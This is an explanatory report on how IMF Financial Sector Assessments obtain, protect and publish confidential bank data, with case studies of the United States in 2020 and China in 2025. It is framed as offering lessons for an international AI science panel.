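# IMF Financial Sector Assessments: confidential national data, publication by consent, and the lessons for an international AI science panel

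## What a Financial Sector Assessment is and which countries must have one

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank have reviewed countries' financial systems since 1999 under the Financial Sector Assessment Program (FSAP). The IMF monitors its members' economies and lends to governments in difficulty, and the World Bank finances development. For each review, a team of specialists studies a country's banks, insurers and financial markets, and the public bodies that oversee them, and judges how the whole system would fare in a crisis. According to the IMF's *2021 Financial Sector Assessment Program Review*, 157 member countries had undergone at least one review by the end of 2020. Together they held 99.7 percent of the world's financial assets.

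To judge whether a country's banks are sound, an IMF team needs confidential figures that the banks give to their regulators, and no rule obliges the government to share them. The assessment programme has nonetheless run for more than 25 years. An international scientific panel on AI would face a similar difficulty, except that private companies rather than governments hold most of the information it would need.

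### Why the programme began

The Asian financial crisis, which began in Thailand in 1997, brought down currencies and banks together in several countries. The IMF already reviewed each member's economy regularly through Article IV consultations, named after the article of its founding treaty that obliges members to take part. These consultations covered the whole economy, and the IMF and its members concluded from the late-1990s crises that financial systems needed closer study.

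The IMF and World Bank launched the FSAP in May 1999 as a one-year trial in twelve countries, including Canada, Ireland, India, Cameroon, Iran and Lebanon. Their staff paper *Financial Sector Assessment Program (FSAP)* (2000) gives the reasons for it. The IMF wanted better material for its consultations, and the World Bank wanted a firmer basis for its development work. A joint programme would also keep them from giving a government conflicting advice and make the most of a small pool of experts. Central banks and supervisory agencies from other countries lent staff to the teams, which made the assessments partly a peer review. After the trial, the two boards agreed to continue the programme, with a target of about 24 countries in the following financial year.

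### What a team examines

A supervisor is the public agency that licenses and inspects banks and can order them to change their conduct. Bank capital is the part of a bank's funding that belongs to its owners, and it absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. Supervisory data is non-public information on individual banks, such as the quality of their loans, that a supervisor collects under its legal powers.

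Since 2009 every stability assessment has had the same three parts, which the IMF calls pillars:

- **Risks.** The team identifies the main near-term threats to the financial system and estimates how likely and how damaging each one is. Its principal tool is the stress test, a calculation of how much capital banks would have left after a specified severe shock, such as a deep recession combined with a fall in house prices.
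- **Oversight.** The team judges whether supervisors do their job effectively, whether the various agencies work together, and whether the country's own analysis of financial risks is any good.
- **Crisis management.** The team asks what would happen if a large bank failed: whether the central bank could lend to banks short of cash, whether deposit insurance would work, whether the law provides a way to wind the bank up, and what the failure might cost the public purse.

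The emphasis within this framework varies a good deal between countries. Before each review, staff draw up a table of the main risks facing the country and use it to decide where to spend the team's time. *2021 Financial Sector Assessment Program Review*, a background paper on scope (Oura, Eckhold and colleagues, 2021), reported that 87 percent of the national officials who answered a survey thought the analysis suited their country's circumstances. For 2025, according to the IMF's web page *Financial Sector Assessment Program (FSAP)*, the IMF planned to stress-test the seven largest banks in France, look at the supervision of large technology firms in China, and look at crisis management in Switzerland after the collapse of Credit Suisse.

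### Who does the work, and in what order

The IMF conducts assessments alone in advanced economies and shares the work with the World Bank in developing and emerging ones. Under a division of work adopted in 2009, the IMF is responsible for the stability assessment, and the World Bank adds a development assessment of longer-term matters such as broadening a shallow financial market or reforming state-owned banks. The two parts can take place at different times. In Azerbaijan, for example, the World Bank did its part in 2022 and the IMF scheduled its own for 2025. In some smaller economies the World Bank may lead a narrower assessment. The World Bank's *Financial Sector Assessment Program (FSAP)* reports that the Bank has conducted 270 assessments in 121 client countries.

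The IMF usually sends a small team, with a mission chief and at least four or five others, according to its FAQ page, *Financial Sector Assessment Program*. When the World Bank takes part, it sends a team of about the same size. One or two more assessors join for each international standard that the team grades. A mission, or working visit to the country, lasts about two weeks. A first assessment typically takes two missions and a later one usually one, sometimes after a preparatory visit of three or four days.

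The IMF and the authorities (the central bank, finance ministry and supervisors of the country under review) first agree on the scope of the assessment. At least two months before the mission, the IMF team sends questionnaires, including requests for the bank-level figures that a stress test needs, and asks for answers a month before the mission. If the team will grade the country against an international standard, the authorities also prepare a self-assessment. The IMF advises them to set up a secretariat to manage the requests and replies. During the mission, the team meets officials, banks, other market participants and trade associations. At the end of the last mission, it gives the authorities a full written summary.

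Staff then write the report for the IMF's Executive Board, whose directors represent the member countries. The authorities may comment on the summary and the supporting papers, but they do not see the report itself for comment before it goes to the Board. After that, they can ask only for factual corrections. The Board normally considers the report together with the country's Article IV consultation.

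Canada's most recent assessment took about nine months from the first visit to the Board's conclusion. The IMF team visited in October and November 2024 and again in February 2025, and staff completed the report on July 1 (IMF 2025). The Board concluded the assessment on July 18 without a meeting, under a procedure that lets a report pass if no director asks to discuss it.

In the years before the 2021 review, the IMF carried out 12 to 14 assessments a year, which took up about 3 percent of its direct spending. An assessment took an average of 4.1 staff-years for the 29 jurisdictions then required to have one, and 1.5 for the others. The IMF attributed the difference to the size and complexity of the financial systems. The authorities in the assessed jurisdiction put in a median of about one staff-year of their own.

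### The documents

A single assessment produces several papers for different readers.

| Document | Contents | Main reader |
|---|---|---|
| Aide-mémoire | Full summary of findings and recommendations | The authorities |
| Technical note | One subject in depth, such as stress tests or deposit insurance | The authorities, especially the agency responsible for that subject |
| Detailed Assessment Report | Graded review of how far the country observes an international supervisory standard | The authorities, especially the supervisor under review |
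| Financial System Stability Assessment (FSSA) | Key findings and recommendations on stability | The IMF Executive Board |
| World Bank assessment | The Bank's own concluding report, where it takes part | The World Bank's Board |

The FSSA is the main document and is what most outsiders mean by "the FSAP report". Technical notes and Detailed Assessment Reports support it, though not every country has all of them. None of the recommendations are binding, but later IMF teams must check what the country has done about them and tell the Board.

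### How a voluntary service became partly compulsory

At the start any country could decline. The two boards hoped in 2000 that every member would eventually volunteer, and many did. The weakness of the arrangement was that a country whose banks mattered to the whole world had the same freedom to stay away as any other. The IMF's own evaluation office wrote in 2006 that the programme was a distinct improvement in financial monitoring but that its voluntary nature was a problem. The global financial crisis followed, and in September 2010 the Executive Board made stability assessments compulsory, every five years, for 25 jurisdictions with "systemically important financial sectors". (The IMF speaks of jurisdictions because Hong Kong, which is not a member in its own right, is on the list.)

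IMF staff chose the 25 jurisdictions with an index that combined the size of a financial sector with the strength of its links abroad. In 2013 they moved to a network method. They mapped cross-border bank claims, holdings of shares and debt, and how closely share prices moved together, then used an algorithm to find clusters of tightly connected countries. Denmark, Finland, Norway and Poland joined the list, bringing it to 29. In the 2021 review, staff kept the method with small changes but applied it with two different cut-offs for ignoring small links. The usual cut-off gave 32 jurisdictions. The lower one, about half as high for links between banks, added 15 more, which the Board placed on a ten-year cycle.

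The method measures how much harm a country's financial trouble could do to other countries, not how likely that trouble is. Staff considered choosing countries by likelihood but decided against it, partly because a review takes a long time to prepare and partly because publicly naming a country as high-risk could alarm the markets.

Official sources give different numbers, but the 2021 review settles the count by naming every jurisdiction: 32 are assessed every five years and 15 every ten, for a total of 47. Greece, Indonesia, Portugal and Saudi Arabia joined the five-year group in 2021, and Poland moved from it to the ten-year group. *Leading by Example*, from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation among the major economies, also gives 32 for the five-year cycle. The IMF's page of frequently asked questions gives a total of 47 but lists 33 jurisdictions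 on the five-year cycle and 15 on the ten-year cycle, which add up to 48. The extra jurisdiction may be the euro area, which has its own assessment every five years but is not one of the 47, though the IMF does not explain the figure.

The euro area needs separate treatment because its members have handed the supervision of their largest banks to a European body. Only countries can be members of the IMF, so that body has no obligations to the IMF under the treaty. The IMF therefore holds the member countries responsible, and it cannot complete a consultation with a member until it has had the chance to discuss the policies that member has delegated.

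The 2025 programme included China, Canada, the euro area, France, India and Switzerland under the five-year rule, and Slovakia, last assessed in 2007, under the ten-year rule. Azerbaijan, Moldova, Oman and Uzbekistan requested their assessments. Portugal was among the countries added to the list in 2021, when it had gone more than ten years without an assessment. The IMF's published Board calendar shows that directors considered Portugal's FSSA with the Article IV consultation on June 17, 2026, and the IMF's *Portugal* (2026) describes the risks as moderate.

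The list may change again soon. The Board expects to revisit the criteria at least every five years, and the next review of the programme was due in 2026, according to ONBC, the office that represents the Nordic and Baltic countries at the IMF. The Board had not finished that review by late June.

### What "compulsory" covers

A country on the list must undergo the review, but it does not have to supply data on individual banks or let the IMF publish the report.

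The duty is narrow because the Board did not create a new obligation in 2010, and the 2021 version of its decision repeats that it imposes none. Members had already agreed, under Article IV, to consult the IMF about policies that affect economic stability, and the Board made the assessment part of that consultation for countries on the list. A listed member must therefore consult, and its authorities must "make themselves available for discussions with Fund staff". The provision that sets out this duty does not mention bank-by-bank figures. In practice virtually all authorities now share such data for stress tests, but within limits that they largely set themselves.

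A country must consent before its FSSA is published, whether the assessment was compulsory or voluntary. Grading a country's supervisor against international standards is also voluntary, even if the country must undergo the stability assessment.

In addition to any legal duty, FSB members have made a political pledge to undergo an assessment every five years, whichever IMF cycle they are on. This pledge is stricter than the IMF's rule for Argentina and South Africa, the two FSB members outside the five-year group. South Africa's last FSSA dates from February 2022 and Argentina's from 2013. In a table current to May 2024, the FSB expected Argentina's next assessment in 2026 and noted that the country's IMF loan programme had made scheduling difficult.

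### The penalty for delay

The only sanction for a member that delays a compulsory assessment is publicity. Under a 2012 Executive Board decision, the IMF publishes a list of members whose Article IV consultation or compulsory stability assessment is more than 18 months late (IMF, 2025). The IMF does not fine these members, and its decision on compulsory assessments does not provide for loss of voting rights or access to loans.

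The timetable also allows more than five years between assessments. The deadline is the first due date for an Article IV consultation after the fifth anniversary of the previous Board discussion. Consultations normally fall due once a year, so the deadline can come almost six years after that discussion, and the 18 months start only then. A country on the five-year cycle could therefore go roughly seven and a half years before its name appeared. The Netherlands came close to that, with reports in April 2017 and April 2024, as did Japan, with reports in July 2017 and May 2024. Russia has gone far past it. Its last FSSA came out in July 2016, and the FSB's table showed the next assessment due to finish in 2027.

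The IMF has issued the list twice in 2026. The February edition is current to the end of 2025 (IMF, 2026), and the August edition to June 30. The August edition's title still mentions compulsory stability assessments, but the IMF's summary (2026) describes only a table of members with late Article IV consultations. Channel Africa's *Sudan remains on IMF delayed consultation list amid ongoing instability* reports that Sudan is one of them. The summary does not show that every stability assessment is on time, and Russia's dates suggest that its assessment is late.

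## How assessment teams obtain confidential bank data

An IMF team has no power to demand a bank's figures, either from the bank or from its government. The IMF's founding treaty, the Articles of Agreement, does oblige members to supply economic statistics. The minimum required by Article VIII, Section 5 includes data on foreign-exchange reserves, trade, national income and prices. But under the same section, members don't have to supply information in such detail that "the affairs of individuals or corporations are disclosed". A government can therefore withhold data on an individual bank's bad loans without breaching the treaty.

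Outside that exception, members undertake to provide information that is as detailed and accurate as practicable, and to avoid mere estimates where they can. A Board summing-up in a compilation by the IMF's Legal Department adds practical rules for the required statistics. Staff and a country can agree on how the country will supply a given indicator. If they have not agreed, internationally accepted practice applies, and a country with limited statistical capacity may use a different definition.

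The IMF needs a member's agreement to obtain anything beyond the required information. Assessment teams get bank-by-bank data through such agreement, even in a compulsory review.

The United States wrote the same exception into law in 1945. When the IMF requests data under Article VIII, Section 5, the president may require any person to supply the information essential to answering the request, and anyone who refuses faces a penalty. But the law, as it appears in Justia's *2013 US Code* (2013), forbids the government to pass the information on in such detail that "the affairs of any person are disclosed". In American statutes "person" normally includes companies, so the government could force a bank to produce its figures for the IMF and still be unable to send them in a form that identified the bank. The ban covers only information collected under this power, so it does not settle what the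 Federal Reserve, the US central bank, may do with the data it already holds as a supervisor.

### How the team asks

The IMF advises a country to set up a secretariat with representatives of the central bank, the supervisors and any other agency involved. Each agency appoints a coordinator, normally the same person who represents it on the secretariat. The team's requests and the country's replies all pass through the secretariat, which helps when an answer needs information from several agencies. For instance, a supervisor may hold the inspection reports on a bank, while the central bank holds the figures on that bank's short-term funding.

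The questionnaires cover data for the stress tests, general questions about financial stability, and any standards the team will grade. Under IMF guidance, staff should not request information that is already public. The timetable gives the authorities about a month to reply and the team another month to check the answers before the mission. If staff discover only on arrival that figures are missing, they have little time to obtain them and rerun their calculations.

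The confidential part of the request commonly covers each bank's balance sheet, its liquidity (the cash it could raise quickly if depositors or lenders withdrew their money) and other supervisory data. Sometimes the authorities also provide details of the country's official reserves and a sample of examination reports, which are the supervisor's records of its inspections of individual banks. These reports help the team judge the supervisor as well as the banks, because they show what the inspectors looked for and what they told each bank to fix.

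During the mission, staff visit banks and other firms to learn about market developments and how the firms manage risk. They do not ask for proprietary or business-sensitive information at these meetings, and normally get the confidential figures from the supervisor instead.

A government worried about confidentiality can ask the team for a formal letter of undertaking, or ask it to sign a confidentiality protocol, before sharing any data. The letter commits the team to protect what it receives, but the country does not promise to supply any particular data in return. The IMF's guidance sets dates for the country's reply but no penalty if the reply is late or incomplete.

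### What the team can check

Countries give access in several ways, which differ in how much of the final result the team can verify for itself.

| Form of access | What the team can check | What it must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor hands over data on each bank | Every step from the data to the result, and whether the data fits the banks' published accounts | That the banks reported accurately and the supervisor left nothing important out |
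| Team reads the data on the supervisor's premises | Individual entries, and whether the totals add up | The same, plus anything it had no time to read or could not test again after leaving |
| Supervisor supplies totals for groups of banks | The condition of each group as a whole | How losses would fall on the banks within a group |
| Supervisor or banks run the team's scenario | Whether the results look plausible for that scenario | The data, the model and the calculation |
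| Public data only | Every step, which outsiders can also repeat | That nothing important lies in what banks do not have to publish |

Several of these arrangements date from the programme's first months. IMF and World Bank staff reported in November 2000 that some countries' confidentiality laws had kept teams from seeing data on individual institutions. Those teams used totals for groups of banks instead, which made their stress tests less reliable. In other countries, banks with their own stress-testing models ran the tests themselves, using parameters agreed with the team, and shared the results. In still others, the data did not exist or was too poor to use.

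According to the same staff paper, authorities "have been willing to provide requested information, if available". This is slightly inconsistent with the passage on confidentiality laws, and most likely means that officials cooperated as far as their own law allowed. The paper's account of these restrictions does not name the countries, so readers cannot tell which early assessments relied on grouped figures.

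Grouped figures are a serious handicap because a strong bank's capital cannot be used to cover a weak bank's losses. The IMF's *People's Republic of China Financial Sector Assessment Program Financial System Stability Assessment* (2025) illustrates this with data that China supplied on each bank. Staff simulated a severe downturn at 55 banks and measured their core capital as a share of their assets, with riskier assets counting for more. In a group of 28 city commercial banks and one international bank, the combined ratio fell to 5.4 percent, just above the regulatory minimum of 5 percent. With totals alone, the team would have concluded that the group passed, but six of the 29 banks fell below the minimum.

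A test run by the banks or the supervisor is harder for the IMF team to assess. Their estimate may well be better than the IMF's would be, because a bank knows its own hedges and loan contracts in detail. But a bank would rather not report that it fails, and a supervisor may not welcome evidence that it has let a weak bank keep operating. The team can compare the results with public accounts or its own rough calculation. If they disagree, it needs its hosts' permission to examine the model and find out why.

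The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office nevertheless favoured relying more on national stress tests in some countries. *IMF Financial Surveillance* (Lamdany, Takagi et al., 2018) found that assessments of the largest and most sophisticated financial systems used a great deal of staff time and brought diminishing returns. It suggested that where the authorities already ran good tests regularly, the team could review the models, design the scenarios and discuss the results instead of building its own test.

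This would save effort and reduce the amount of confidential data that had to be shared. But a sound model gives a wrong answer if its data are incomplete, and reviewing the model would not reveal that. Lamdany and colleagues also described the IMF's access to necessary data as still "constrained" and said that a stress test of the global financial system would depend on more detailed data about the largest institutions. Their proposal suits a country whose supervisor the team already has good reason to trust, but to establish that trust, staff need to see at least some of the underlying records.

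### The United States in 2020: several kinds of access in one review

The 2020 assessment of the United States shows how much access to data can vary within a single country. IMF staff tested 34 banks, 70 insurance groups, about 2,000 mutual funds and 208 money market funds. According to the IMF's *United States Financial Sector Assessment Program Technical Note* (2020), the solvency test of the banks relied mostly on public and non-confidential data. The Federal Reserve's own annual test uses detailed models and confidential supervisory data, and IMF staff warned that the two tests' results were not directly comparable.

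American regulators make financial firms publish large amounts of information that many other countries treat as confidential, which allowed the team to test banks and funds without supervisory files. Anyone else with the skill and patience can use the same sources, which would be impossible if the test relied on confidential data.

The team nonetheless listed several things it could not do:

- It could not test the banks' trading books in detail. A trading book is the set of securities and contracts that a bank holds to buy and sell, and the public figures did not let staff account properly for hedges or short positions (bets that a price will fall).
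- Its liquidity test covered a single period of 30 days, because that is what banks disclose. Teams in other major financial centres typically also look at one day, five days and three months.
- It could not work out how many of the banks' assets were already pledged to other lenders, and so unavailable in an emergency, because it had no such data.

The gap in the liquidity test is probably the most important of these, since a bank can run out of cash in well under 30 days. The Federal Reserve filled part of this gap by running a liquidity test itself, using supervisory data, for six of the country's eight global systemically important banks (banks whose failure could damage the world financial system).

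IMF and Federal Reserve staff also jointly analyzed how trouble might spread from one bank to another, an arrangement meant to keep the underlying supervisory reports confidential. The analysis indicated that if one of the six banks failed or ran short of cash, the effects on the others would be relatively small. The IMF describes the work as its own product and not the view of the US regulators. This makes the IMF responsible for the conclusion, but outside readers still cannot check the data behind it.

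The team did use confidential supervisory data for insurers. State regulators, not the Federal Reserve, are the main supervisors of American insurers, so different officials controlled the data. An agreement with "the authorities" can mean several agreements with agencies that have different laws and practices.

The reliance on public data may have had one unplanned benefit. The mission took place in February and March 2020, just as the pandemic reached the United States, and most of the team's data ended in September 2019. Staff later reran the bank solvency test with figures for the first quarter of 2020 and the IMF's June forecasts. They did not update all the other tests, citing the speed of events. They did not mention access as a reason, but staff can repeat a test from Washington more easily when the new figures are on a public website than when a supervisor has to approve another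 transfer.

### China in 2025: a great deal of data, with the main risk left out

For the solvency test, China's authorities gave the IMF team confidential supervisory data on the 55 largest banks, which hold close to 80 percent of the banking sector's assets. For the tests of liquidity and of links between banks, they supplied data on 111 banks. In the previous assessment, in 2017, the team tested 33 banks using a mixture of public data and data it requested from the banks and the authorities.

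Obtaining bank data for China's assessment took some effort on both sides. The IMF team visited China four times between July 2023 and September 2024, and China's representative on the IMF Executive Board later recalled "many rounds of discussion" about the data for the bank tests. In its report, the team thanked the Chinese authorities for having "persevered" in providing the data.

The authorities did not tell the team how much each bank had lent to property developers or to local government financing vehicles, which are state-owned companies through which Chinese local governments borrow, largely to pay for public works. Many of these vehicles had relied on income from land sales and were in difficulty after the property market fell. IMF staff estimated their debt at 46 percent of GDP at the end of 2023, with banks holding three-quarters of it. They also estimated that 39 to 46 percent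 of the debt needed restructuring. The IMF called banks' exposures to developers and financing vehicles "the most acute" current risk to the system. The team had supervisory data on most of the banking sector but lacked the figures that would show which banks stood to lose most.

Staff also had no supervisory data on small banks, many of which they considered the most vulnerable in the country. For a large number of village banks and rural credit cooperatives, they had no public data either. Even for the 55 large banks, the team lacked a full breakdown of loans by type, information on how many loans were secured on property, and detailed data on interest rates for loans and deposits of different lengths. Staff warned that the missing loan data might have led them to underestimate the risks.

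China's representative rejected this account in a statement published with the report, saying that the authorities had provided "the required regulatory data" and that the scope was significantly wider than in 2017 and in line with recent stress tests in other countries. The representative had a good case on the number of banks, since the 55 included held around four-fifths of the sector's assets. But the IMF's main complaint was about the information it had requested on particular loans at those banks, which adding more banks to the sample would not have supplied.

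The authorities evidently had at least some of this information. The representative's statement cited central bank figures showing that 21 national banks held 74 percent of one category of loans to the financing vehicles, and that these loans made up 3 percent of the 21 banks' total lending. It also put the share of such loans that were non-performing, meaning that the borrower had stopped paying or seemed unlikely to pay in full, at 0.21 percent for national banks and 0.10 percent for local ones. These totals are reassuring if accurate, but they do not show whether a few lenders hold a dangerous share of the remaining 26 percent. Bank-by-bank figures would have shown this. A low rate of bad loans is also weak evidence when banks can extend a struggling borrower's credit.

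Chinese banks did provide special data on climate risk in the same assessment. For the IMF's technical note *People's Republic of China* (2025), the team obtained a dataset from the country's 20 domestic systemically important banks through a one-off request, and used it to study how a move away from coal and oil would affect the banks. A team can therefore sometimes get figures that no supervisor collects routinely. This also suggests that the obstacle with the financing vehicles was probably political sensitivity rather than the difficulty of assembling bank data, though neither side has said so.

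The access agreement limited what the team could publish as well as what it could see. Staff also tested a drop in demand, with falling prices and lower interest rates, and reported that banks would lose about as much capital as in the main scenario. Readers cannot check this finding because staff could not publish the numbers. The authorities considered these results to be outside their agreement with staff on the use of confidential data.

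### What happens when the country says no

When a team is refused data, it uses what else is available. In China it combined the supervisory figures with public data and added simpler calculations of its own. Staff estimated capital losses at small banks by applying the rate at which similar but larger banks lost capital in the main test. This suggested that many more banks would fall short of the required capital. The approximation is reasonable, but it assumes that small banks would lose capital as fast as larger ones, which is doubtful if they start out weaker.

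Large Chinese banks must hold extra capital in proportion to their importance, but the authorities did not provide each bank's requirement, so staff also had to assume these figures. They used 1.5 percent for the four largest banks, 1 percent for the next two and 0.5 percent for another 14. They found that 31 of the 55 banks would fall below their full requirement in the severe scenario, though that number depends partly on the assumed figures. They also found that 12 would fall below the basic 5 percent minimum, a result that does not depend on those assumptions.

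Estimates based on public substitutes for confidential data can be wrong, and the country that withheld the better data is well placed to identify the errors. To estimate the debt of local government financing vehicles, staff used commercial databases covering about 3,700 of them. China's representative objected that staff had counted some debt twice, because 1,016 of these companies published accounts that already included their subsidiaries and staff had removed the subsidiaries' debt for only 205. By this reckoning, the total was at most 51 trillion renminbi, not 58 trillion. The representative also argued that staff had included debt that local governments would repay and had overlooked assets that the companies could sell.

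The double-counting objection is specific and may well be right. If so, the IMF's total was about 14 percent too high, and the debt was nearer 40 than 46 percent of annual output. That is still a very large sum, and the correction does not show which banks hold it. An outsider cannot easily settle the dispute, because the IMF's estimate plausibly contains an error and the party that objected to it holds the figures that could replace it.

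An assessment team cannot audit the data it receives. It has no right to enter a bank, open loan files or question bank staff under oath, so it depends on what banks tell the supervisor and what the supervisor passes on. In China, banks had reported for several years that less than 2 percent of their loans were non-performing. IMF staff doubted that this reflected the true state of the loans. They suspected that banks were keeping the figure down partly by selling bad loans to state-backed asset management companies, possibly at inflated prices, but they had very little information about the prices. China's representative replied that the sales went through open bidding and that this view "lacks objectivity". The IMF could not send inspectors to examine the sales, as a supervisor could, so it could only record the disagreement and recommend that the authorities publish basic data on prices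 and recoveries.

Staff often turn a data gap into a recommendation in this way. The China team advised the central bank and the banking regulator to do the more detailed analysis themselves, with data that the IMF had not seen, and gave the advice high priority. This may be the most practical response, since the authorities would have to act on the results. But the IMF and its other members may never learn the findings.

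The published documents for both countries disclose the gaps. The US technical note states its limits near the beginning. The IMF's report on China states in its executive summary that missing data limited "the scope and depth" of the risk assessment, and its main text identifies the loans that the authorities did not disclose. The press release is much less clear. It reports that Executive Directors were "broadly reassured" by the stress tests and wanted better data quality and "accessibility". It does not mention that the authorities had withheld each bank's exposure to the financing vehicles and developers, so the tests lacked the figures for what staff considered the most pressing risk.

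## How the data is protected and reported without naming banks

When a government shares its banks' figures with the IMF, someone could leak them, or the IMF could publish a finding that lets readers work out which bank is in trouble. Either could set off a run, in which depositors rush to withdraw their money because they expect others to do the same. A run can bring down a bank that would otherwise have survived. To reduce these risks, the IMF restricts who may see the data and leaves detail out of what it publishes.

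### The Confidentiality Protocol

In March 2000, when the programme was still in its trial year, IMF and World Bank staff wrote rules for assessment teams to encourage banks and governments to share sensitive documents. The IMF's *Confidentiality Protocol* gathers the two institutions' existing rules into one text that a team can show to a hesitant supervisor, and adds no new policy. The authorities receive a copy before the first mission, and participating banks can ask for one.

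The protocol has three classes of sensitive information.

| Class | Who may see it | How staff must handle it |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly confidential | The team leader and deputy; team members working directly on the subject; their immediate supervisors, if they need it to manage the work; the heads of the IMF and World Bank or their representatives | Mark every page; lock it away when not in use; send it in a sealed envelope inside an unmarked one, or as an encrypted or password-protected file; track it in a control log |
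| Confidential | The whole team; their supervisors and department heads; the managers responsible for the country; the heads of both institutions or their representatives | Mark the cover and first page; keep it out of view; send it in a marked envelope |
| For official use only | All staff, and in some cases national officials and other international organisations | Mark the cover and first page; keep it from the public |

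The team leader chooses the confidentiality class after consulting whoever provided the information, and the two can agree to let other named people see the information. The drafters wanted staff to use the lowest suitable class and expected them to need the strictest one rarely. But in their 2005 handbook for assessments, the IMF and World Bank required the strictest class for stress-test results and for information on specific institutions.

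A document that quotes classified material receives the same classification as its most sensitive source. Without this rule, an analyst could copy a bank's figures into an ordinary memo and remove their protection. E-mails that contain such material may go only to people entitled to see the original.

Bank data usually becomes less sensitive with age. Disclosing a bank's current cash position could start a run, while the same figure from ten years ago would probably be of only historical interest. A team that puts information in either of the top two classes must therefore try in good faith to agree with the provider on when, or under what conditions, the class can be lowered. The protocol sets no default date, so the original class stays in place unless they agree.

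Outside experts are a particular worry because some work for other countries' central banks, and others come from private firms that might do business with a competitor of the banks under review. The team leader must consult the authorities about every consultant before the first mission, and again before adding one later, and must take the country's concerns about security into account. The country has no formal veto, but if it objects strongly it can decline to share its data, so a sensible team leader would rarely insist on a consultant it opposes.

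Unless their contract already contains the same terms, each consultant signs a letter confirming that they have read the protocol and promising not to disclose sensitive information or use it for private advantage. The promise continues after the assignment ends and lapses only for information that has been declassified for public use.

The protocol is weakest on what happens after a breach. The IMF and the World Bank each deal with their own staff under their own rules, and each deals with the consultants it hired. The protocol adds no penalty of its own and no compensation for a bank harmed by a leak. It also does not require the institutions to tell the country what happened.

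Some governments may want a stronger promise of confidentiality, and the IMF's published statements differ on whether they can have one. Its FAQ page offers the letter of undertaking mentioned earlier. *The Fund's Framework for the Treatment of Confidential Information* instead offers a "comfort letter" that explains the existing rules, and says staff are "generally not authorized to sign separate confidentiality undertakings". Assessment teams may be an exception, or the two may be the same letter under different names. Countries do sometimes get specific terms, as China did in 2025.

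### Why the Executive Board does not see the figures

The IMF says that confidential data stays within the assessment team and does not go to the rest of the IMF, the World Bank or the Executive Board. This slightly overstates the restriction, because the protocol also gives some managers access. Board members, however, are not on the access list for either of the top two classes of data.

Staff can normally withhold data on individual banks from the IMF's Board, even though the Board considers the team's report. Under the general rule in the IMF's *2026 Guidance Note on the Fund's Transparency Policy* (2026), staff may not withhold information from the Board if a member is obliged to report it or if directors need it to make a decision. Data on individual banks normally meets neither condition, because members have no duty to supply it and the Board is judging a country's financial system,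 not the soundness of a particular bank. The guidance also tells staff to keep confidential information about individual institutions out of FSSAs, and the IMF's *Portugal Financial System Stability Assessment* (2026) states that these reviews do not assess the stability of individual institutions.

There is also a practical reason to keep the figures from directors, who represent governments. Supervisors would probably hand over less if they expected a bank's figures to reach officials in countries where its competitors are based. That could happen even with the precautions staff take when they share other confidential material with the Board. They typically use a secure platform open to each director and to individually authorized officials in member countries. They send the most sensitive papers as encrypted, uniquely identifiable documents that directors may not copy or share.

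If management decides that directors need a confidential fact and the country refuses to let management share it, management should not recommend Board action. The Board then makes no decision, which the IMF evidently considers better than making an uninformed one.

Because of this secrecy, directors cannot check the team's calculations. The IMF's internal reviewers face a similar limit, because the 2005 handbook bars strictly confidential material from circulating for review except as the protocol allows. They can question the method and the wording, but most of them cannot look up a bank's figures. In Portugal's case, the Board considered the main report without the finished technical note on the stress tests, which staff completed three weeks later, on July 8, 2026.

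### Courts and leaks

If a bank failed a year after an assessment, its shareholders might sue the supervisor for letting it keep operating and ask a court to subpoena the IMF's stress-test results. The IMF would cite Article IX, Section 5 of its founding treaty, which makes its archives "inviolable".

The IMF reads this phrase broadly. In its view, nobody can be forced to produce a non-public IMF document without the IMF's approval, even if a government or third party holds the copy. Documents the IMF receives from others have the same protection, and it releases them only if their author agrees. A supervisor therefore keeps control of a file after sharing it with a team. If it is unclear whether someone supplied information in confidence, the IMF assumes that they did.

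This is the interpretation of the IMF's own Legal Department, whose guidance cites no court ruling on the point. It concerns the IMF's archives, while the records a supervisor keeps for its own use presumably remain subject to its own country's law. The shareholders in the example might therefore still get from the supervisor much of what they wanted.

Immunity from a subpoena does not prevent leaks, and at least one confidential assessment document has leaked. *Before Lebanon's current financial crisis, central bank faced a $4.7 billion hole* (2021), a Reuters story carried by Arab News, describes an aide-mémoire that the IMF gave the Lebanese authorities in April 2016. The date matches one of the two assessment missions listed in the IMF's *Lebanon Financial System Stability Assessment* (2017). The central bank appeared to have ample reserves of $36.5 billion, but the IMF team arrived at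 minus $4.7 billion after subtracting gold and what the central bank owed to commercial banks. The public learned this only after the financial system collapsed in 2019.

The Swiss newspaper *Le Temps* obtained related material. It included a warning that most Lebanese banks would not have enough liquidity in a crisis, according to L'Orient Today's *IMF removed more than a dozen pages of a 2017 assessment*.

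The findings in these two accounts concern the central bank and the commercial banks as a group, so they are not evidence that data on a named bank has leaked. They do cast some doubt on the IMF's statement that it has "an excellent record of maintaining confidentiality", which appears on a page last updated three weeks after the Reuters story. However, the Lebanese authorities also had the aide-mémoire, and Reuters did not reveal its source, so the leak may not have come from the IMF.

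The IMF's duty of confidentiality continues after a leak. Staff do not normally treat leaked information as public, so they can still remove it from a report after newspapers have printed it.

### From secret figures to a public finding

The second risk is that the IMF's own report gives a bank away. A small invented example shows how easily this can happen.

In this example, a country has three banks, and each must keep capital of at least 4.5 percent of its risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier assets count for more. All amounts are in billions. Risk-weighted assets are held constant for simplicity. In a real downturn they would usually rise as loans became riskier, which would lower the capital ratios further.

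| | Risk-weighted assets | Capital before | Ratio before | Loss | Capital after | Ratio after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank A | 100 | 12 | 12% | 5 | 7 | 7% |
| Bank B | 200 | 20 | 10% | 12 | 8 | 4% |
| Bank C | 30 | 4.5 | 15% | 0.9 | 3.6 | 12% |
| **System** | **330** | **36.5** | **11.1%** | **17.9** | **18.6** | **5.6%** |

Only B fails. It needs capital of 9, which is 4.5 percent of 200, and has 8, so its shortfall is 1.0.

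The team now wants to tell the public that there is a problem without naming B. Suppose it writes that one bank with 61 percent of the system's assets fails. Banks publish their size, so anyone can divide B's assets of 200 by the system's total of 330 and see that the bank is B.

Leaving out the market share may not be enough, because two other figures that don't identify the failing bank separately can identify it together. If the report gives the bank's ratio as 4 percent and its shortfall as 1.0, a reader can work out that the bank is half a percentage point below the minimum, and that half a percent of its risk-weighted assets is 1.0. Those assets must therefore be 200, which again identifies the bank as B.

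Readers can also work out a single bank's result by subtraction. If the report gives the capital left in the whole system (18.6) and in the banks that passed (10.6), the difference is the capital left in the one bank that failed. Banks can do this more easily than outsiders because they know their own results. If the team publishes a combined result for A and B, A can subtract its own result to get B's. A combined result for three banks is safer because no single member can separate the other two.

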